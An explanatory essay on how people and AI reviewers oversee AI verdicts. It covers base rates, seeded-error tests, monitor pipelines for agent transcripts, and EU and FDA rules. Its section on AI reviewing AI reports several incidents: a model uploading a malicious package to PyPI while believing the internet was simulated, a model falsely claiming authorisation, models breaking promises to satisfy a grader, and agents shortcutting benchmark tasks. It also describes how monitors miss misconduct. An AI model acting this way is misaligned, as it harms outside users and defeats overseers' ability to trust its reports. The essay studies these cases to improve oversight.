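The predictions were close and ranked the designs almost correctly. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Routing the hard cases to people improved on that slightly, but showing those people the AI's probability added almost nothing. Combining people's own assessments optimally with the AI's would have given about 75.3%, hardly better than routing. At least in this task, recording people's verdicts first could have improved accuracy only a little.

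Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. However, their accuracy suffered mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier X-ray experiment had the opposite problem, so the same training would not suit both groups.

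The shortcut assumes that only the probability matters, not which cases produced it or how it is worded on screen. That assumption is unlikely to hold if people and the AI tend to find the same cases difficult for the same reasons. Here their assessments were only weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.20), which favoured the method. The method would need a new test before anyone used it for X-rays.

A new AI, however, requires no new human experiment if the assumption holds. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would be right 86.4% of the time on its own with web access, and that the best routing would raise this to 86.7%. That routing would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. If people decided every case while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83%. The 0.3-point gain from involving people may not be real, because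 12 of a sample of 20 supposed errors by Sol came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the collection.

Routing also relies on the AI's confidence staying calibrated. If the malfunctioning heart-sound AI had reported 95% confidence throughout, a router would have sent physicians none of its errors. People should therefore also get a random sample of the cases on which the AI is confident.

### When to ask a second reader

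When overseers judge a case before seeing the AI's label, a clinic can tell whether the label changed their minds. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large change could automatically trigger a second human opinion. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, this rule would have caught every switch to the AI's answer. In normal use, most such switches may be corrections, so a clinic that reviewed them all would spend much of its time confirming that the AI was right.

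A second reader is worth asking only if her opinion could change the decision. In the general practice, the odds of an abnormality are 0.65 when the AI labels a recording abnormal and the doctor hears nothing wrong. Suppose that, among such recordings, a second doctor would hear nothing wrong in 50% of abnormal hearts and 80% of healthy ones. If she hears nothing wrong, the odds fall to 0.65 × 0.5/0.8, or 0.41. When a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the action line is 0.5, so her opinion can spare the patient a referral. When a miss is four times as bad, the line is 0.25, so the patient needs a referral whatever the second doctor hears.

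The second doctor should not see the label or the first doctor's verdict. Without the label, she would hear a murmur in 50% of these abnormal hearts and 20% of the healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If the label persuades her to report a murmur in half of the recordings she would otherwise have called normal, she will report one in 75% of the abnormal hearts and 60% of the healthy ones, and the ratio will drop to 1.25. Her agreement with the AI would then be very weak evidence that the label is right, though it would look like confirmation.

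### Choosing a design

Which cases overseers should review depends mainly on whether they are more accurate with the AI's help than the AI is alone, measured separately for confident and doubtful cases. If they are more accurate only on the doubtful cases, as in the fact-checking experiment, they should get those. If they are less accurate at every level of confidence, having them review every case will lower accuracy, and they would do more good by checking a random sample for signs that the system has changed.

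When the AI is about as accurate as the overseers, the overlap in their errors matters more. If they make different mistakes, it makes sense to record both verdicts separately and examine the disagreements more closely. If the same murmurs or ambiguous sentences tend to mislead them both, the money is better spent on a different kind of evidence, such as an ultrasound, than on a second reader.

These choices depend on how much time overseers have for each case. An inspector with ten seconds per container will probably enter a compulsory verdict without much thought, even if it comes before the AI's label. The port would do better to let the scanner clear the containers with the lowest scores, so that inspectors have more time for each of the others. A doctor with several minutes can reasonably record a verdict before seeing the label, especially if the practice uses those verdicts to monitor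 the AI.

The more harm an error can do, the easier it is to justify a slow procedure. Boarding a foreign ship is rare, dangerous and hard to undo, so the military could have justified assigning a second analyst to the report on the Chinese ship. That analyst would have received the manifest and the intercepts without the chatbot's finding, and written down what the cargo appeared to be.

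## Reviewing an AI's verdict on another AI

AI systems also label the work of other AI systems. One model may grade another's answers, check its code for security holes or search its past activity for misconduct. The person who gets the verdict can usually open a transcript containing the reviewed model's instructions, its actions, their results and often its written reasoning.

AI companies use this arrangement to supervise agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the usual procedure. After the agents have acted, a model called a monitor reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones. People then examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and choose a response.

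### What a flag is worth

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain misconduct. The monitor flags 95% of the transcripts with misconduct and 1% of the harmless ones. On average it will flag 9.5 bad transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Most flags are wrong even though a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95, far higher than the heart-sound AI's 8.8, because the odds of misconduct were only 1 to 9,999 before the flag.

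One person would need 337 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to read the flagged transcripts at 20 minutes each. The company could have a second AI check the flags first. Suppose this AI upholds the flags on 90% of the bad transcripts and dismisses 95% of the false alarms. Suppose also that a human reviewer then recognises 90% of the bad transcripts that remain and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones.

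| Stage | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second AI | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 7.7 | 2.5 | 75% |

The second AI cuts the reading to about 20 hours. Without it, the same human reviewer would confirm flags on 8.6 bad transcripts and 50 harmless ones, so about 85% of the confirmed flags would still be wrong. A flag is a good reason to read a transcript, but nobody should report it as a finding until they can point to the specific actions that were wrong.

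These figures assume that the two AIs make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd but harmless commands confuse both, the second might dismiss only half of the false alarms. The reviewer would then have about 510 transcripts to read, and fewer than 2% of them would be bad.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the figures that companies have published on monitoring. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. Automated filters and AI summaries help choose those 50, so AI decides what happens to nearly all the flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags at once, people would need about two years to read them at that pace, though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

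The filters can also discard real cases. Companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain misconduct. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many then pass the later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flagged 95% of the attacks and the filters kept half of those, people would see fewer than half of the attacks.

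Misses in ordinary use are almost impossible to count directly. In the example, someone would have to read about 200,000 unflagged transcripts to find one the monitor missed. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues calculate in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) that a usable estimate of sensitivity takes about 100 verified cases, which means reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% are bad. If only 1 in 10,000 were bad, it would mean reading a million. A stated sensitivity of 95% for rare misconduct therefore almost certainly comes from synthetic cases, and it applies to real misconduct only if those cases resemble it.

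### The agent's own account

Unlike a heart recording, a transcript may contain the agent's own argument that it did nothing wrong, which can mislead both the monitor and the reviewer.

It misled Anthropic, which in 2026 published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated.

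In its first report, Anthropic accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. To test Mythos 5's account, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from the transcript in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model clearly described incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or 1% of its actions.

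That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that the original model often ignored. A fairer comparison uses another Anthropic model that spent part of its run investigating whether its internet was real. It classed 31% of the evidence as real, while a fresh copy classed 66% as real. This gap is smaller but still large, which suggests that a model's earlier commitments affect how it interprets new evidence.

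Anthropic also tested monitors that read models' reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A human reviewer who starts with the reasoning could easily make the same mistake. A safer approach would be to look first at what the agent did and the results it got, write down a verdict, and then read the agent's explanation.

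The explanation can still be useful evidence of what the model understood. At one point Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real users and "not okay". Questioning a model afterwards is less reliable. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access a real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

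### When the verdict is "no problem"

Like the breast-screening readers, AI reviewers can be misled more by a false all-clear than by a false alarm. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied language models that check code for security holes with help from a static-analysis tool, a program that examines code without running it. They used pairs of functions, one with a known vulnerability and the other with the repair, and varied only the tool's notes. Some notes falsely listed a missing safety check as present, while others listed a check as missing when the repair had added it.

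The false assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often increased it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models could have tested the assurances against the code in the same way, but they disputed them much less often than the false alarms. The pattern held on average in seven other models from four vendors, although its size varied.

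Telling the models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction added 18 points in the first set of tests but failed on new code. It worked better to check each of the tool's claims in a separate call to the model, and then show the auditor which claims were false. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. An overseer who gets a verdict of "safe" should therefore find out whether the AI checked the code itself or repeated a tool's claim.

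A second AI's agreement may add very little. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, a 2026 study, tested two AI verifiers on files of evidence about computer networks. The researchers planted one visible defect in each of 24 files, such as an out-of-date snapshot or a reading that a later one contradicted. Both verifiers accepted all 24. A simple rule-based program rejected them all, but the researchers had written it to find the four kinds of defect they planted. The verifiers' agreement was worthless here. Both were small OpenAI models, so they may have had similar weaknesses.

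Using models from different companies may help, but *Transect* (2026), which describes software for analysing agent transcripts, warns that this doesn't guarantee independent errors. The software sends some low-confidence or disputed labels to another model for review, along with a random 5%. The random sample matters because a mistake that all the models share will never show up as a disagreement. The reviewing model may still change a correct label.

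A clean verdict also covers only what the judge was looking for. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models descriptions of chest scans that contained a nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. The models reported the second finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. They never mentioned it when told to report only the nodule, but that omission followed the instructions.

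Newer models may do better, and one leading model that Shin tested mostly reported the danger anyway. But the result is a good reason to read "no data theft found" as an answer to a narrow question. In a test with 24 scenarios, Shin had a separate AI critic look for anything important that the first answer had left out, and it restored every omitted finding. A critic with such open instructions would probably also raise more false alarms, which matters a lot when only 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad.

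### Models that learn what the grader wants

Training can teach a model to aim for a good grade. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. They trained one copy of each version further on invented documents in which the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences.

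The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more than the earlier version's on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

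These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to released models, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The finding still affects how much an overseer should trust a pass. Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of sound work and 20% of flawed work, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of sound work. If a new model has learned what the judge looks for, its flawed work might pass 60% of the time, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. An overseer who still used 4.5, based on the judge's record with older models, would trust the pass far too much.

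### Helping people to judge

Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is a critic, an AI that points out flaws in another AI's work, so a person can check specific objections instead of searching the whole answer. Another is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

Some experiments have found that debate helps people, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confirmation bias* that earlier studies mostly compared it with "consultancy", a weak alternative in which one AI argues for an answer that is right only half the time. Agreeing with such an AI is no more accurate than tossing a coin. Real overseers usually deal with an AI that argues for the answer it thinks is right, and is right more often than not. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test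 in which any method helped people more than consulting a leading AI of this kind did.

In their own first study, 192 online participants answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants gave a first answer, questioned the chatbot GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot was right 75% of the time when it answered the questions directly.

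The published counts imply that people ended up with the right answer about 82% of the time when the chatbot's direct answer was right, and 38% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, people would improve on a chatbot only if it was right less than about 68% of the time. The 38% also overstates how well people correct wrong answers without the chatbot's help. In 20 of the 72 cases where people got past a wrong answer, the chatbot had supported the right one during the conversation. In 40 others, people had worked out the answer from what the chatbot told them or caught it contradicting itself, which a more consistent model would do less often.

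Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. As in the Google DeepMind study, this made no clear difference overall. It did improve accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also got a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten people who did the research without AI help were right 73% of the time.

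After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even in a group that earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. People may have confirmed one true statement in the explanation and taken it as support for the conclusion.

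Another possibility is that the evidence was misleading. GPT-4 learned from much the same web pages they searched, so a source that misled the model could mislead participants too. The group without AI help was too small to settle this, but its accuracy suggests that people could instead spend the same 20 minutes researching without seeing the AI's answer. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, an answer both reached would be right about 89% of the time.

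Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people using a chatbot beat both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot did worse. The successful participants may have answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it will help less as fewer questions remain that overseers can answer and models can't.

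### Readings that changed a score

Reading transcripts has been most clearly useful for checking benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks automatically score an agent as pass or fail. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents act as airline customer service staff. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges then read the transcripts without seeing the official result and assessed whether the agent should have passed. The researchers also checked each question by hand.

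They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the official answer broke the airline policy the agent had been told to follow. Others had ambiguous instructions or mistakes in the database. The 13 models they studied had succeeded in all five attempts on an average of 20.8% of the tasks. Without the flawed tasks, the average was 40.0%.

Part of that increase comes from the method. Judging by the two averages, agents reliably passed fewer than 2% of the tasks the researchers removed, and removing any set of tasks that every agent fails will raise the average. The correction is convincing because people checked each task and could say what was wrong with it. But a search that starts from failures will tend to miss tasks that agents passed when they shouldn't have, so the true score could be lower than 40%.

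Other readings have lowered scores, or shown that a pass meant little. In one task that Mohl and colleagues examined, an agent had to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. It copied the labels from the plotting code without running the programs. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found the official fix for a software bug by looking in the project's history. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the airline benchmark, but that customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often.

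AI scanners can help find such cases, but their reliability varies widely. Mohl and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw. For tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 86%. For broken tools, Sonnet 4.6 had a sensitivity of only 17% and a specificity of 92%. Its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 2, so they were almost no help in deciding whether a tool had failed.

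Many false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context about the benchmarks. One benchmark deliberately leaves out software packages so that agents have to install them, and the scanners reported the missing packages as a fault. Another asks agents to hack into systems, and the scanners flagged almost every transcript for seeking out-of-bounds information. A person who knows how the benchmark works can overrule these labels with confidence.

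However, the human verdicts in this study's final test were not independent of the scanners, because the graders could see the scanners' output while they worked. They may have accepted some of the scanners' mistakes or looked less carefully where the scanners found nothing. Mohl and colleagues also acknowledge that the graders may have missed flaws in long or technical transcripts.

### When nobody can read the record

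Some transcripts are too long for anyone to read. According to Mohl and colleagues, a single benchmark task can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 5,000 hours to read even 100 million tokens. Other transcripts are short enough to read but full of code that the overseer doesn't understand.

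An overseer who can't follow a transcript will probably find nothing wrong with it, whether it is bad or harmless. Finding nothing wrong therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so under the rule for yielding, the overseer should keep the probability that the label justifies, which may be low. A flag from the monitor in the first example still has less than a 1% chance of being right, and the overseer should pass it to someone who can read the code instead of dismissing it or acting on it.

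Overseers can also replace reading with narrower checks. The simplest is to have an ordinary program look for facts that would settle the matter, such as whether an agent contacted an outside address. After its hacking incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the search flagged and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Such a search misses any incident outside the transcripts it covers. The company's first search had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which included one of the four incidents.

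If the question needs judgement, an AI can direct the overseer to the few places that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces tests for systems that pick out the consequential decisions in a software agent's work for users to verify. Anthropic has described a method for finding misconduct spread over many conversations, in which a model summarises each conversation and then summarises the summaries. The model flags clearly harmful use even if it doesn't match any listed harm, and people read what it flags. But a summary is itself an AI's verdict on what matters, so reviewers should compare some summaries with the full text.

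Researchers with access to the model can also run experiments on it. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to the PyPI attack and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise just as often, in about 45% of runs. Reading the original transcript could not have shown this, because it contained only the model's claim that it was in a simulation, not what the model would have done without that belief.

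## Testing whether overseers use the evidence

Anthropic's researchers learned more about Mythos 5 by changing the evidence it received than by reading its explanations. An organisation can test its overseers in a similar way, by putting wrong labels on some cases and recording whether the overseers accept them. It's easier to count how often overseers reject the AI's labels in ordinary work, but this override rate is hard to interpret.

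### The trouble with override rates

A falling override rate, like the one in the blood-clot study, may mean that overseers have good reason to trust the AI or that they have stopped checking. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that the same override rate can lead to very different decision quality. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, and overseers reject 30 of its answers. If they reject the 30 wrong answers, all the final decisions are correct. If they reject 30 right answers, only 40 decisions are correct. If they choose the 30 at random, about 58 are correct.

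Adding the final accuracy helps, but only alongside the override rate. Two teams using this AI could both get 60% of decisions correct. One might reject 70 answers, catching all 30 errors but also throwing out 40 correct answers. The other might reject only 10 answers, all of them correct, and catch none of the errors.

A very high override rate indicates a problem. If an AI is right 90% of the time and overseers reject more than 20% of its answers, most of their rejections must be mistakes, and they would make fewer errors by accepting every answer.

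Asking overseers how much they trust the AI cannot replace measuring what they do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people can express high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them.

### Measuring reliance

An organisation needs to measure, at a minimum, how accurate overseers are when the label is right and when it is wrong. It should compare each figure with the accuracy of people who judge the same cases without a label. Otherwise it will blame the AI for mistakes that overseers would have made anyway. Raees and Papangelis found that the traditional measure of over-reliance has this flaw, because it counts every wrong label that a person accepts.

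If overseers record a verdict before they see the label, the organisation can also measure how often they change their minds for better or worse. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

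Both leave out cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it would be right about half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, the figures were 39% and 69%.

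Participants without explanations kept 72% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, but they also kept 70% of their wrong ones. They mostly stuck to their first answer whether or not it was correct. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two figures together suggest otherwise. If the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers changed add up to about 100%, people are switching at the same rate for good and bad advice. With explanations the sum was 108%, a slight improvement, and the rise in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

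These measures require overseers to give a verdict before they see the label, and doing so can change their behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their initial guess, and that many real workflows don't ask for one. Where overseers normally see the label at once, it is better to test them that way and have a separate group judge the cases without labels.

Published results can't replace a local test. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, and about a third used a simulated AI.

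### A test with 200 cases

If 2% of an AI's labels are wrong, a hospital would need about 2,000 cases with known answers to see how its doctors handle 40 errors. It can reach 40 errors sooner by adding deliberately wrong labels, called seeded errors.

Suppose the hospital prepares 200 heart recordings with known diagnoses. The label is right for 160 of them and wrong for 40. One group of doctors judges the recordings without labels, and a similar group judges them with labels.

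| | Correct without labels | Correct with labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 wrong labels | 32 (80%) | 20 (50%) | −12 |
| 160 right labels | 128 (80%) | 152 (95%) | +24 |
| All 200 | 160 (80%) | 172 (86%) | +12 |

The labels improved accuracy overall, but they led the doctors to misjudge 12 of the 32 seeded errors that they would otherwise have judged correctly.

Signal detection theory helps explain this result. Here a hit means rejecting a wrong label, and a false alarm means rejecting a right one. Doctors who don't see the labels give verdicts that contradict 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.7 and a criterion of 0. For doctors who see the labels, the rates are 50% and 5%, so d′ is 1.6 and the criterion is 0.8. They can tell wrong labels from right ones almost as well as doctors who don't see them, but they need much stronger evidence to reject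 one. A doctor who never listened to the recordings would have a d′ of about zero, so d′ would have fallen sharply if many of them had stopped listening.

Now suppose the hospital warns its doctors about automation bias and repeats the test with new recordings. They reject 28 of the 40 wrong labels, but also 24 of the 160 right ones, up from 8. The d′ is still 1.6, and total accuracy drops to 82%. The warning made the doctors more willing to reject labels but no better at telling wrong ones from right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the same analysis to language models that review other systems' recommendations, points out that a change in willingness to reject and a change in ability to discriminate have opposite implications for design.

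The sample is small, however. The 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n cases is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 20 out of 40, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the doctors' true accuracy on such errors could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The loss of 30 points could be as small as 10 or as large as 50. The test is good evidence that the labels do some harm, but it doesn't measure the harm precisely. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take almost 400 seeded errors. The margins are wider still if the verdicts come from only a few doctors, or from a few recordings used repeatedly. Ranking individual doctors on 40 errors each would be unfair, because one who caught 26 might be no better than one who caught 20.

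### When real errors are rarer

One label in five was wrong in the test. If real errors are less common and the doctors behave in the same way, the balance changes:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Doctors without labels | Doctors with labels | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| 5% | 80% | 93% | 95% |
| 1% | 80% | 95% | 99% |

As the AI's error rate falls, doctors benefit more from its labels but do less to improve its accuracy. At an error rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 labels are wrong. The doctors fix 25 of those but also reject about 48 correct labels. They improve on the AI's accuracy only if more than about 9% of its labels are wrong.

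The review could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong label does more harm than rejecting a right one. The harm would have to be about twice as great at an error rate of 5%, and about ten times as great at 1%. These figures assume that the doctors' habits stay the same. People who rarely see an error will probably look less closely, so they may catch fewer than half of the errors.

### Checking the cases the AI did not flag

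Seeded errors don't show how many true cases the AI misses in ordinary work. If a port opens only the containers its scanner flags, it will never learn about contraband in the others, so it has to open a random sample of those as well.

Suppose the port's original system handles 100,000 containers a year. It flags 6,700 of them, of which 1,800 hold contraband, and labels 93,300 "clear". Inspectors open 300 randomly chosen "clear" containers and find no contraband.

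This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 1% of "clear" containers held contraband, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample therefore rules out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. In general, after a clean sample of n cases, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. At a 1% rate, 933 of the 93,300 "clear" containers would hold contraband. The system would then be catching only 1,800 of 2,733 loads, a sensitivity of 66% instead of the 90% it had in the original trial.

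To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the port would need a clean sample of 3,000. If inspectors overlook a fifth of the contraband in the containers they open, the limit from a clean sample of 300 rises to about 1.25%.

The port can find more misses for the same effort by opening a larger share of the containers that scored just below the threshold. If it opens one in ten of these, each load it finds there represents about ten such loads. But it must also open some with very low scores, because a broken scanner could give any container a low score. Inspectors shouldn't know which containers the AI labelled "clear", since they may search those less thoroughly.

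### Detecting drift

A test covers one group of people using one version of a system, and both can change. In the Google DeepMind study, quotations helped new fact-checkers but made no measurable difference once the workers had practice. Raees and Papangelis found that few researchers have studied how reliance develops over time.

Routine counts can give an early warning between tests. Suppose a hospital's doctors record first verdicts, and these normally disagree with 10% of the AI's labels. In a week with 200 cases, the hospital should expect about 20 disagreements. Chance alone would produce 33 or more, or 7 or fewer, only about once in six years, so a week like that is worth investigating. To catch a slow decline, the hospital should also compare recent months with the period just after the original test, because a comparison with the previous month could miss a change of one percentage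 point at a time.

A change in the disagreements between the doctors and the AI could have several causes. The hospital can run the AI again on stored recordings with known diagnoses. If the labels differ from before, the software has changed. If the labels match, the hospital can give the doctors a new set of seeded errors. If the doctors do as well as before, the most likely explanation is a change in the patients or the equipment.

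The hospital should repeat the full test at regular intervals and after any update to the AI, its threshold or its display. A new version will make different mistakes, so seeded errors modelled on the old version become less realistic. The group without labels must repeat the test too. If doctors lose skill because they rely on the AI, their unaided accuracy on the 40 seeded errors might fall from 80% to 60%. The loss caused by the labels would then seem to shrink from 30 points to 10, even though accuracy with labels was still 50%. The hospital should therefore keep the original baseline for comparison.

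### How a test can mislead

Overseers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual. An organisation can avoid this by mixing seeded errors into the normal workload, as long as someone withdraws each one before anybody acts on it. Staff should know that the practice exists, but not which cases are seeded. Knowing this may make them more careful, but that extra care will extend to their real work too.

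Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an AI that checks another AI's labels may also perform differently under test.

Seeded errors can also be too easy to catch. The simplest way to create them, labeling randomly chosen healthy recordings "abnormal", would make doctors look much better at catching false alarms than they are, because the healthy recordings that an AI flags by mistake in ordinary work are often hard for doctors to judge too. Reusing the system's own confirmed mistakes is safer.

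Finally, the reference answers may be wrong in the AI's favour. Suppose an AI makes 40 errors in 200 cases, and the experts who decide the correct answers can see its labels. If they accept 10 of the errors, the AI will appear 85% accurate instead of 80%. An overseer who rejects all 40 wrong labels will seem to have made 10 mistakes, while one who accepts those 10 will seem to have judged them correctly. The experts should settle their answers before they see any AI output, and preferably use later evidence such as an ultrasound.

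Some questions have no settled answer. In an example from *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the developer of a system that selects job candidates sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its standard of fairness. It's unclear whether an employer's overseer has to accept that standard. If the overseer and the developer disagree about what is fair, a test can't establish that the overseer was biased.

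### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as of 27 July 2026. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

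Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for police, migration and border work if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Article 14 has no rule on whether the second person may see the first one's verdict, although seeing it could make the second check almost useless.

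These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 without changing it, and took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now support AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level.

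The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong labels, or how they would perform without the AI. Regulators might ask for these figures under other parts of the Act, and the Commission must issue guidelines on Article 14, which could recommend a test. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that, for now, only expert testimony can prove that automation bias occurred or that an oversight scheme is prone to it. Results from tests with seeded errors would give such an expert stronger evidence.

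The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Software that gives recommendations to health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance that the FDA finalized in January 2026, explains these criteria. One requires the developer to intend that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

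To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a review. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 revision removed most of the wording that made such software automatically fail a different criterion, but added time pressure and the level of automation to the discussion of independent review.

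The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or signals, however well its output is explained, so the heart-sound AI would remain a device. The guidance doesn't cover the requirements that devices must meet.

For software that might be exempt, the guidance says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases" and doesn't specify what to measure. A developer could show that clinicians can find and understand the basis for a recommendation without testing whether they reject a wrong one. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance would require a hospital to find out that its doctors accept 20 of 40 wrong labels, or that they would have accepted only 8 if they had judged the recordings first and kept to their own verdicts.
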